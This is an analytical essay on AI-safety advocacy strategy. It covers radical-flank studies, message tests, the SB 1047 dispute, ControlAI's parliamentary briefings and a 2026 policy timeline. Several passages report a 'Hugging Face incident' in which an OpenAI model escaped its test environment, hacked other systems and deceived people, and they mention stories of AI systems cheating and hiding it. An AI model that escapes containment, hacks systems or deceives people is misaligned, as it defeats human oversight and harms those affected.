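In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested groups instead of policies, and separated a group's demands from its tactics. Participants read about a campaign group that was randomly given a moderate or radical demand, and peaceful or radical tactics. They then read about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone.

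The first experiment had 1,116 participants and was about animal rights. The radical demand was to end all human consumption of animals, and the radical tactics included dousing meat trucks in blood and, in some cases, advocating violence against farmers. The second experiment had 1,656 participants and was about climate change. Its radical group demanded an end to all fossil fuel use within a year, threw stones at oil workers' cars, or did both.

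The table gives the average support for the moderate group.

| What the first group did | Animal rights, 7-point scale | Climate, 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demand, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised average support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second. Both increases are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics made the moderates seem less radical, and people then identified more with the moderates. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

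Radical demands had no clear effect on support for the moderates. The second row of the table is the closest to MIRI, which makes drastic demands peacefully. Support for the moderates was slightly higher in that row than in the first, but chance could easily explain the difference, since each group had about 280 people in one experiment and 410 in the other.

Radical demands sharply reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the first group was 4.46 when its demand was moderate and 2.53 when it was radical. Radical tactics reduced support less, from 3.94 to 2.99. A group that makes a bold demand to help its allies may therefore lose a lot of its own support and do the allies little good.

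Simpson and colleagues admit that their design favoured contrast, because people read about the two groups within minutes of each other. With a longer gap, dislike of the radicals might have carried over to the moderates. Participants also did not hear from opponents insisting that the two groups were really one.

For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a disruptive protest by Just Stop Oil, a group known for blocking roads. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil over about two weeks also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The association is unlikely to be due to chance, but people weren't randomly assigned to hear about the protest, so those who followed the news closely might have changed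 their minds for another reason.

### When radicals damage the cause

Other experiments are less encouraging for radicals. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six, on causes ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. People supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property. They thought the actions immoral, felt less connected to the movement, and identified with it less. The dilemma is that the same actions can attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

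These results are consistent with those of Simpson and colleagues, who also found that radicals make themselves unpopular. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preregistered experiment on 8,001 French citizens, found that the damage spread beyond the radicals. Participants read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger losses for more extreme protests. The experiment also tested for a benefit to a more moderate climate group and found none.

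Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies, of 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in the UK. Participants thought less of activists who blockaded and spray-painted property, but the researchers found no evidence that support for the wider climate movement fell.

Perhaps the most realistic test is *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, in which Vandeweerdt and a co-author drew 100 articles at random from two years of British press coverage of disruptive environmental protests. They compared 2,573 people who had just read one of the articles with 649 who hadn't. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3%, from 47%, while the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5%, from 54%. These results are preliminary and come from reading a single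 article, and the effects might add up or wear off. They suggest that people can become more supportive of a policy while identifying less with its supporters.

All these studies concern protest tactics, while most bold demands about AI are only words. Tactics could still become a problem for AI campaigners. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. If the public confuses the two groups, PauseAI could lose support over something none of its members did or wanted.

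### Asking for too much first

People who defend overstating sometimes compare it to bargaining. Psychologists have studied one version of this, the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one.

In a 1975 experiment, Robert Cialdini's team asked 72 students at Arizona State University to spend two hours chaperoning young offenders at the zoo. Students who had first refused a much larger request, to volunteer regularly at a juvenile detention centre for two years, agreed to the zoo trip much more often. A German team repeated the experiment 45 years later with 410 people on a campus in Cologne. Its lead author writes in SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time* that the pattern was almost exactly the same. FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* also lists the replication as successful.

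The usual explanation is that people feel they should return a concession. If that's right, the technique works only when the same person makes both requests and gives up the first. It would not help a moderate group while a more radical group keeps demanding a ban. It would not help MIRI much either, because MIRI asks for the off-switch but still wants a worldwide shutdown, so it has conceded nothing.

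An adviser could use the technique on a legislator by demanding a ban that the adviser doesn't want and then settling for a reporting law. But the students were deciding whether to do a stranger a small favour, and they knew what a trip to the zoo involved. A legislator who relies on the adviser to explain the danger may wonder why the adviser is so quick to give up a ban that had seemed vital.

### When does the effect change sign?

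A bold demand can win supporters for a moderate bill by making it look reasonable in comparison, but it can also drive away people who associate the two. Overall support for the bill can therefore rise or fall.

Suppose 500 out of 1,000 voters support a bill that would make AI companies report the results of their safety tests. A researcher then goes on television and demands a ban on superintelligence. Some voters see her as separate from the bill's sponsors, with different aims. The bill now looks modest to these voters, and 8% of them switch from opposing it to supporting it. The other voters assume that the sponsors want a ban too and that the bill is the first step, and 12% of them switch from supporting it to opposing it.

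| Share who lump the two groups together | Voters gained by contrast | Voters lost by association | Support for the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 | 24 | 540 |
| 40% | 48 | 48 | 500 |
| 60% | 32 | 72 | 460 |

The demand helps the bill if fewer than 40% of voters lump the groups together, and hurts it if more do. In general, if *a* is the share who lump them together, *s* is the rate of loss among those voters, and *c* is the rate of gain among the rest, the net change is *c*(1 − *a*) − *sa*. This is zero when *a* = *c*/(*c* + *s*), which here is 0.08/0.20, or 40%. If *s* were three times *c*, the demand would hurt the bill once more than 25% of voters lumped the groups together.

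Both sides can try to change *a*. Opponents can call the bill a first step towards a ban, and sponsors can say publicly that they disagree with the researcher. But if the sponsors privately want a ban, that statement is a lie, and the voters who lump them with her are right about their aims. Sponsors who openly practise second-best advocacy have to accept that some people will judge the small bill by the large one.

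The total can also mislead, because a few undecided legislators often decide whether a bill passes. The researcher might win over 40 voters but lose the one committee member whose vote the sponsors needed.

### Tests of messages about AI

Few published experiments involve AI, and most of these test which dangers to talk about, not how much to demand. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests that this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced.

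Trippenbach and colleagues take the danger of extinction seriously, and they want campaigners to use everyday concerns to build public demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. A campaign that followed this advice without mentioning its fear of extinction would be understating its concerns, at least if it planned to bring up that fear later. The study's results suggest that such a campaign might recruit more people. They do not show that those people would go on to support measures to prevent extinction, which is the harder part of the plan.

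In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to record their reactions. The script began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophe. The first version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

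The second version replaced the three executives with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and deceived people. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible to them. The researchers had made other changes to the script, including an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole improvement. Focus groups are also too small and too carefully chosen to represent national opinion.

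According to Engagious, participants in the first round supported six specific policies, including government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This partly supports the view that advocates can win moderate rules without mentioning extinction. But the second round suggests that people will listen to warnings about extinction if someone gives them a concrete reason to worry. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the US put on itself, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement, which sounds bolder than a reporting law but answered their objection better.

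Noah Wilson tested four short texts about catastrophic risk on 100 Americans and posted the results on the EA Forum. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned, but there was no control group, and 20 of the participants were his friends and relatives. He also asked people how much the text had changed their minds, which encourages them to say it had. He found no statistically significant difference between the texts, so campaigners can't use his pilot to choose between the arguments.

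In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They concluded that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. A bold demand could therefore also do harm by making AI look like one party's cause, even if nobody thinks the demand itself is extreme.

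None of these tests directly measured the radical flank effect on AI, which would mean showing people a demand to ban superintelligence and then measuring their support for a weaker law. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found that headlines about extinction did not make people care less about present harms, but they also varied the danger people read about rather than the policy being demanded.

### From protesters to expert advisers

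The research on protest is a poor guide to what happens when an expert advises a legislator. Participants in the experiments knew what meat and petrol were, so they could decide for themselves whether it was reasonable to ban them within a year. A legislator who has never thought about superintelligence has to rely more on the adviser's credibility. An extreme demand might damage that credibility, as Levin feared. It might also convince the legislator that the danger is serious, because a respected scientist would not ask for something so drastic without a strong reason.

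Contrast also works only if people have something familiar to compare. Most people have some idea of what a moderate environmental group wants. But a law on reporting safety tests may be as new to a voter as a ban on superintelligence, and the voter may see both simply as responses to worries about robots.

The AI safety movement is also small, and its organisations share funders, staff and friends. Animal rights campaigners can plausibly say they have never met the people who throw blood at trucks, but a moderate AI policy group may have the same donors as a radical one. The Trump administration has also already cast effective altruists as a single enemy. In the made-up example, this would raise the share of people who lump the two groups together. This is a reason to expect a stronger association for AI than in the experiments with invented groups, though nobody has measured it.

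Respondents in the 2017 policy experiments were comparing policies, so the results probably apply better to a legislator comparing written bills than to one deciding whether to meet again with the person who proposed them.

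## Has plain speech or careful speech done more in AI politics?

Since 2023, some campaigners have told legislators that AI could kill everyone, while others have kept to milder subjects. Both groups can point to successes, but it is hard to show that their words caused those successes. AI has advanced the whole time, and campaigners can't change the message while keeping everything else the same, as researchers can in an experiment.

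### Soares's case for courage

In June 2025, Nate Soares of MIRI argued for plain speech in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He also asked readers to help promote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, which came out about three months later.

Soares thinks listeners notice how a speaker feels about a subject, so people who sound ashamed of believing in extinction risk get a cool reception and may then blame the subject for it. He uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem in plain words, which a speaker can do politely and without claiming certainty. He suggests telling a senator what you believe, offering to explain it whenever the senator is interested, and working together in the meantime where you agree.

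Soares describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger fear, which the guests shared but had understated, that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity. The official thought this could start in as little as three years.

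Soares can't name the official, but he could publish well-known people's praise for the book. He believed that he and Yudkowsky had approached only seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. People with a loose personal connection to the two men mostly endorsed it too.

Few of the famous people who received unsolicited emails replied, and most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none of them would do so publicly. Their refusal is better evidence of what a politician could safely say in June 2025 than the praise from retired generals and economists. Calling a book important is also a much smaller commitment than backing a worldwide halt.

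Shlegeris agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed, but he thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they're idiots, and they lose an easy chance to ask why anyone would believe it. Soares answered that he didn't want anyone to pretend. He wanted people who disagree about whether the risk is 25% or 90% to stop leading with that disagreement, because both groups think the race to build superintelligence is reckless.

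One commenter doubted that the two groups could share a message so easily, because someone who puts the risk at 25% can imagine many ways a movement to stop AI would make things worse. The commenter compared this to Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime, when so much depended on how it ended. Another user replied that many people in the field privately wish AI development would stop but tell outsiders that stopping is naive. The first commenter admitted sometimes making this mistake and planned to say more consistently, "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this".

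Aside from any question of honesty, understating the danger can also weaken a speaker's case. Some people who think the danger is large argue only that even a tiny chance of catastrophe deserves attention, because that claim is easier to defend. A commenter who read many blogs critical of EA found that the blogs' readers commonly believed EA's whole case rested on tiny probabilities, and distrusted that argument as a rhetorical trick.

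### What did the veto of SB 1047 show?

Soares and a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, learned opposite lessons from its failure. Soares says the bill would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to say far more explicitly that AI could cause extinction and that rules to prevent this needed strong enforcement. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

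The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial, and that a weaker version might have become law. Soares thought the message had been too weak. He quoted Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the US behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares thought neither sounded as if he had heard a warning about extinction, and that both saw an attempt at regulatory capture in an ordinary industry. He found this understandable, because people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports.

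Soares admits that he and his friend each found support for what they already believed, so the veto can't show which of them was right. His other evidence about Vance is also ambiguous. After Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Soares was encouraged that Vance was discussing the real problem. But Cruz had raised much the same worry about China against regulation in general, so a clearer warning may not remove that worry.

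Shlegeris thought a stricter version of SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched to supporting it. He expected that the AI companies and investors who lobbied against the bill would have fought the stricter version too. He believed the bill as written would have somewhat reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though far less than he wanted.

Soares replied that he had wanted a different kind of bill, built around the threat of extinction, rather than the same bill with a few more restrictions. He remembered telling the drafters that this would make the bill less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he said hindsight might have altered the memory. If he remembered correctly, the drafters wanted a law that year, while he was willing to lose one to change what people were arguing about.

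In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This is roughly what Soares's friend would have predicted, and it fits Levin's ratchet model, in which small wins build up. But AI had advanced for another year by then, and SB 1047 may have made SB 53 look moderate.

The friend's opinion also shifted. While advising Soares on which endorsements would impress people in Washington, the friend said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of where the Overton window was. The friend was still unsure that SB 1047 should have been bolder, because a blunt message that worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

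### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI has tested plain speech on more legislators than anyone else in this dispute. Its *2025 Impact report* describes informing lawmakers "without mincing words". The group's staff email politicians they don't know, meet those who reply, explain how superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask for public support.

By its own count in *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries between November 2024 and August 2026. More than 125 British lawmakers and 30 Canadian ones supported its campaigns. One employee did nearly all the Canadian work. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) recalls briefing more than 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025 and counts over 40 public supporters by late November. ControlAI also counts over 100 briefings in the US, though many were for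 congressional staff.

In February 2026, when 112 British lawmakers had signed, Alfour said that the experts who had warned ControlAI about the Overton window "were wrong". He thinks legislators need very little persuading. In his view, most have never heard of superintelligence or what it might do, and they care once someone tells them, because they want to stay alive. He therefore thinks AI policy organisations should focus on getting legislators' attention and informing them before worrying about compromises.

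A critic on LessWrong counted the signatures and found that only 35 came from members of the House of Commons, which has 650. The rest came from the House of Lords or from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic picked five of the MPs at random and searched for what they had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. The critic found either nothing from the other four or remarks about deepfakes and data centres, and doubted that any MP ranked an AI takeover among their five most important issues.

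Alfour answered that the critic had ignored more than 150 briefings and two debates in the House of Lords. The critic apologised for forgetting the debates but was not very impressed by them, since the Lords discuss several subjects every working day. The critic thought that experts would have been wrong to recommend a campaign about deepfakes, but that if they had recommended more money for the UK's AI Security Institute and better tests of AI models, "the jury is still very much out" on which approach worked better.

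ControlAI had campaigned about deepfakes earlier. Habryka accused it of exaggerating the danger and suspected that it mostly wanted to slow down AI. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He says ControlAI's earlier, more traditional work had unclear results, and that progress became noticeable after it switched to direct briefings. That at least compares two approaches within one organisation, but ControlAI also had more money and experience by then, and AI was more prominent in the news.

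### How impressive are the signatures?

lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, compared the British campaign with eight others, working with a co-author. Both belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they disclosed this conflict of interest. About three ControlAI staff, with no contacts in Parliament, had gathered 125 signatures in sixteen months. Nearly half of the politicians who met them without already being supporters went on to sign. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere in the world, the US representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

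The closest comparison to ControlAI was Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. Both recruited about 35 MPs a year, and Zero Hour reached 192 in five and a half years. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. Counting all parliamentarians, ControlAI recruited about 94 a year and Zero Hour about 45. ControlAI's supporters included 32 members of the devolved legislatures, and the other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords.

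ControlAI still did well for a small group with an unfamiliar subject. Zero Hour began after Parliament had already declared a climate emergency, and most voters wanted an EU referendum before the People's Pledge existed. But the comparison doesn't include another AI group that briefed similar politicians more cautiously, so the figures show that blunt briefings can win support, not that they win more than careful ones.

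The statement that British lawmakers sign is also milder than ControlAI's own position. Its signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. They warn that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. They do not ask for the ban that ControlAI wants. ControlAI publishes that aim, so this is second-best advocacy done openly. The number of signatures therefore measures how many politicians will accept a moderate request from a group with a radical goal.

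A stronger test came later, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons warns in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that bills introduced by individual members very rarely become law. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support the ban, but the government answered that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

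A substantial number of British politicians were willing to ask for what experts had supposedly told ControlAI never to mention. They couldn't deliver it, because ministers decide most of what Parliament passes. lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and roughly one with ControlAI.

Supporters may also draw conclusions that ControlAI would not. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who has led the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that AI companies were racing towards something that could threaten humanity's existence. She wanted formal recognition of that threat, with guardrails, but also heavy investment in Britain's own AI so that the country would not depend on American and Chinese models.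 This resembles the reaction that Karnofsky feared in 2023, although Berger had clearly also heard the warning about extinction and saw no conflict between the two aims.

### Recruiting people through other worries

Much of the case for careful speech depends on recruiting people who are worried about jobs, copyright or deepfakes, then telling them about extinction once they trust you. In the discussion of Soares's essay, an organiser who had spent about a year at PauseAI described giving up on this plan. The organiser had expected recruits to be like people who become vegan for the environment and later come to care about animals.

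Most of the expected recruits never joined. The organiser persuaded the administrators of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but got no response. Media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The organiser was not sure why, but came to think that even success would have taken the movement in the wrong direction.

PauseAI still protests about smaller matters, but it now explains why it cares. When it accused Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments made at an international summit in Seoul, protesters mentioned extinction in their speeches, on their signs and even in a comic sketch.

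The organiser's experience seems to conflict with the 2025 tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. But someone convinced by a message about copyright may choose to join an artists' union rather than a group whose name and history are about something else. Another group might therefore have recruited artists where PauseAI failed. The organiser's account is still one of the few first-hand reports of anyone trying the two-stage plan, and the attempt failed at the first stage.

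### What happened before each change in the debate?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Future of Life Institute's open letter followed in March 2023, and the one-sentence statement on extinction in May. Within about six months, the public had seen a startling new product and heard bold warnings from famous scientists and chief executives.

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38% were more concerned than excited. By August 2023 the figure was 52%. In between, people heard the warnings, but they also got used to ChatGPT and saw OpenAI release GPT-4, so the poll can't show how much of the rise came from the warnings and how much from the technology. In June 2025, after two more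 years of better models and steady campaigning, the figure had barely changed, at 50%. The question isn't about extinction specifically, so someone who fears only for their job would count as concerned.

Soares and Yudkowsky's book came out in September 2025, and the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence a month later. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. The House of Lords held its two debates in January 2026. In March, eleven MPs from three parties backed an amendment by Sobel that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. No comparable public shock came between the book and these steps, so this part of the timeline most favours plain advocacy.

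The Hugging Face incident happened in July 2026, and by the end of the month members of both parties in Congress had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require AI companies to maintain the ability to slow or shut down their models, submit them for testing before release, and report serious incidents, according to 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, which uses text supplied by ControlAI. The Act resembles the "off-switch" that MIRI had requested for years. Bills usually take more than a few weeks to write, so the sponsors had probably started before the incident.

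Proposals grew bolder in September, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until regulations were in place. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compared the bill's maximum sentence of 20 years in prison to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) linked the American and British bills to growing fears that AI systems would escape human control. A few days later, International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026) described Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as the latest event to prompt demands that Congress act.

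In July, high-ranking employees of several AI companies asked the US government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI development. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed the same day, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued the companies for conspiring to slow progress.

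Both sides of the argument about candour can cite Amodei's essay. Someone who favours careful speech can say that his call for a slowdown mattered because he still ran a leading AI company, which he could hardly have done after years of demanding a halt. Bensinger and others who accuse him of reassuring the public could answer that he made the call only after an alarming incident and a public resignation had made it much easier.

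None of this produced a federal law in 2026. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* called AI safety legislation unlikely before the November election, though members of both parties were keeping the subject near the top of the agenda. In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, still a draft, would also let it limit how fast AI capabilities grow. The three proposals go well beyond the annual reports in SB 1047 but stop short of the halt MIRI wants.

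A halt would also need other countries to take part. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that even the best plans from AI safety researchers depend on politics. Its example is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 that requires the US and China to reach an agreement by 2029.

### Have the experts forgotten their own caution?

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, remembers asking AI safety experts in Berkeley what they thought of a pause. They told her it was all but impossible, technically and politically. They said the public might support it in polls but didn't care much about the issue, and that existential risk was too "weird" for a mass movement. Three years later, she thought people were already forgetting how impossible it had seemed.

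In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore explains this by how people remember their own opinions. They remember something like "I've always been a more progressive person" and apply it to today's standards, rather than recalling what they believed in a given year. Her main example is gay marriage. Almost no one she knew who was older than her supported it in 2000, and many of those same people now sincerely believe they always did. She thinks this forgetting helps make progress permanent but also makes the next change look harder than it is.

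Her account of the experts deserves some caution too. She names none of them, and she is recalling their opinions after events that she feels have proved her right. If people's memories change to fit the present, campaigners may forget their wrong predictions as easily as experts forget their doubts. The experts' advice to avoid the subject may also have been good in 2023, even if it was bad three years later, after the technology had changed.

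Some of her signs of progress are weaker than they look. She writes that Americans now rank AI danger above abortion or guns, but she doesn't name the poll or give its wording, so "danger" could include lost jobs. She also notes that David Sacks, who had wanted to let the private sector "cook", shared a newspaper column with the comment "Yes", highlighting its argument that development should stop at once if the warnings from AI company chiefs were true. He could agree with that and still think the warnings are false, and his accusations against Anthropic suggest that he does.

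Mitt Romney, the former senator and presidential candidate, is a better example. According to Elmore, he called the risk of extinction from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". But Romney had already written an AI safety bill in 2024, so it is unclear how much he changed his mind.

### Three explanations

Shlegeris believes the window in Washington has shifted "almost entirely as a result of AI capabilities getting better". Davidmanheim takes a similar view of the change in 2023. The timing supports both views, since concern rose sharply after ChatGPT and the boldest bills followed the Hugging Face incident.

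But Berger was amazed at "how far down I had to scroll" in the news to find any report of the attack, and few people in Engagious's focus groups had heard of it. Somebody had to connect the incident to a larger danger before it could change many opinions, and people who had spent years talking about AI systems escaping control were well placed to do so.

Soares accepts that better AI moved the window somewhat but thinks Shlegeris exaggerates its effect. He began meeting congressional staff in the summer of 2023, and their interest was one reason he proposed writing the book. He also thinks stories about AI systems cheating and then hiding it changed minds at least as much as new capabilities did. He guesses that much of the shift came from blunt people who kept taking such evidence to Congress.

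ControlAI's figures give him some support. It had 125 British signatures in early May 2026 and still reported "over 125" in late July and August, so the incident did not bring a rush of new names. Politicians may have been on holiday, or ControlAI may have been slow to update a rounded number. The incident may also have mattered more to existing supporters, some of whom may have moved from backing a vague statement to backing a ban.

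The remaining explanation is that the credit belongs to people who spent years winning the respect of scientists, executives and officials. Plain speakers rely on that respect more than they usually admit. Alfour shares the 2023 statement on extinction with politicians more often than any other piece of evidence, because top academics and the heads of AI companies signed it. ControlAI's British statement opens by citing such people, and Soares advises mentioning the Nobel laureates who are worried when a listener is dismissive. The critic who checked up on Ben Lake noticed that Lake's speech drew heavily on experiments by Apollo, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Alfour had listed that kind of work among the distractions from honest advocacy.

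But the 2023 statement was very blunt, and not all of its signatories owed their fame or their fears to anyone's careful strategy. Hinton, for example, was famous for his research. To credit the people who built credibility through careful speech, one would have to show that the signatories would have stayed silent without them.

### What evidence would separate them?

Each explanation predicts something that the others do not.

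| If this did most of the work | we should find that |
|---|---|
| Events | legislators in countries without AI campaigns became concerned at about the same time, and by about as much |
| Plain advocacy | legislators who heard a blunt briefing went further than similar legislators who heard a careful one or none |
| Earlier credibility-building | respected people who spoke out had changed their minds after contact with the people who were quietly building support |

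The first prediction is the easiest to check, because people around the world saw ChatGPT and could read about the Hugging Face attack on the same day, while Britain and Canada have also had many blunt briefings. If their legislators talk about extinction no more often than legislators in comparable countries without such a campaign, the briefings probably achieved little. Parliamentary records would also show whether individual politicians first raised the subject before or after ControlAI met them.

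Nearly half of the new British contacts who met ControlAI signed its statement, but politicians who accept such a meeting may already be worried about AI. A fair test of briefings would assign meeting dates by lottery. If 200 legislators agreed to a meeting, ControlAI could randomly pick 100 to meet now and meet the other 100 in six months. Both groups would read the same news in the meantime, so a large difference between them just before the second round of meetings would be due to the briefings.

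Two organisations could compare plain with careful speech by briefing randomly chosen legislators and later asking all of them to back the same law. The organisations would need to honestly hold different views, since asking one adviser to hide a belief for the experiment would repeat the conduct that critics object to. Even 100 legislators in each group might not be enough. If both messages worked equally well and about half of each group agreed, chance would still produce a gap of ten percentage points or more about one time in six.

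Credibility-building is the hardest to test, because it happened years ago and mostly in private. Researchers could ask the people who signed the 2023 statement what had convinced them, but if Elmore is right about memory, many will believe they were always worried. Emails and talks from before 2023 would be more reliable. Experts who advise against mentioning extinction could record in advance how many legislators they expect it to put off, and ControlAI could record how many it expects to win over.
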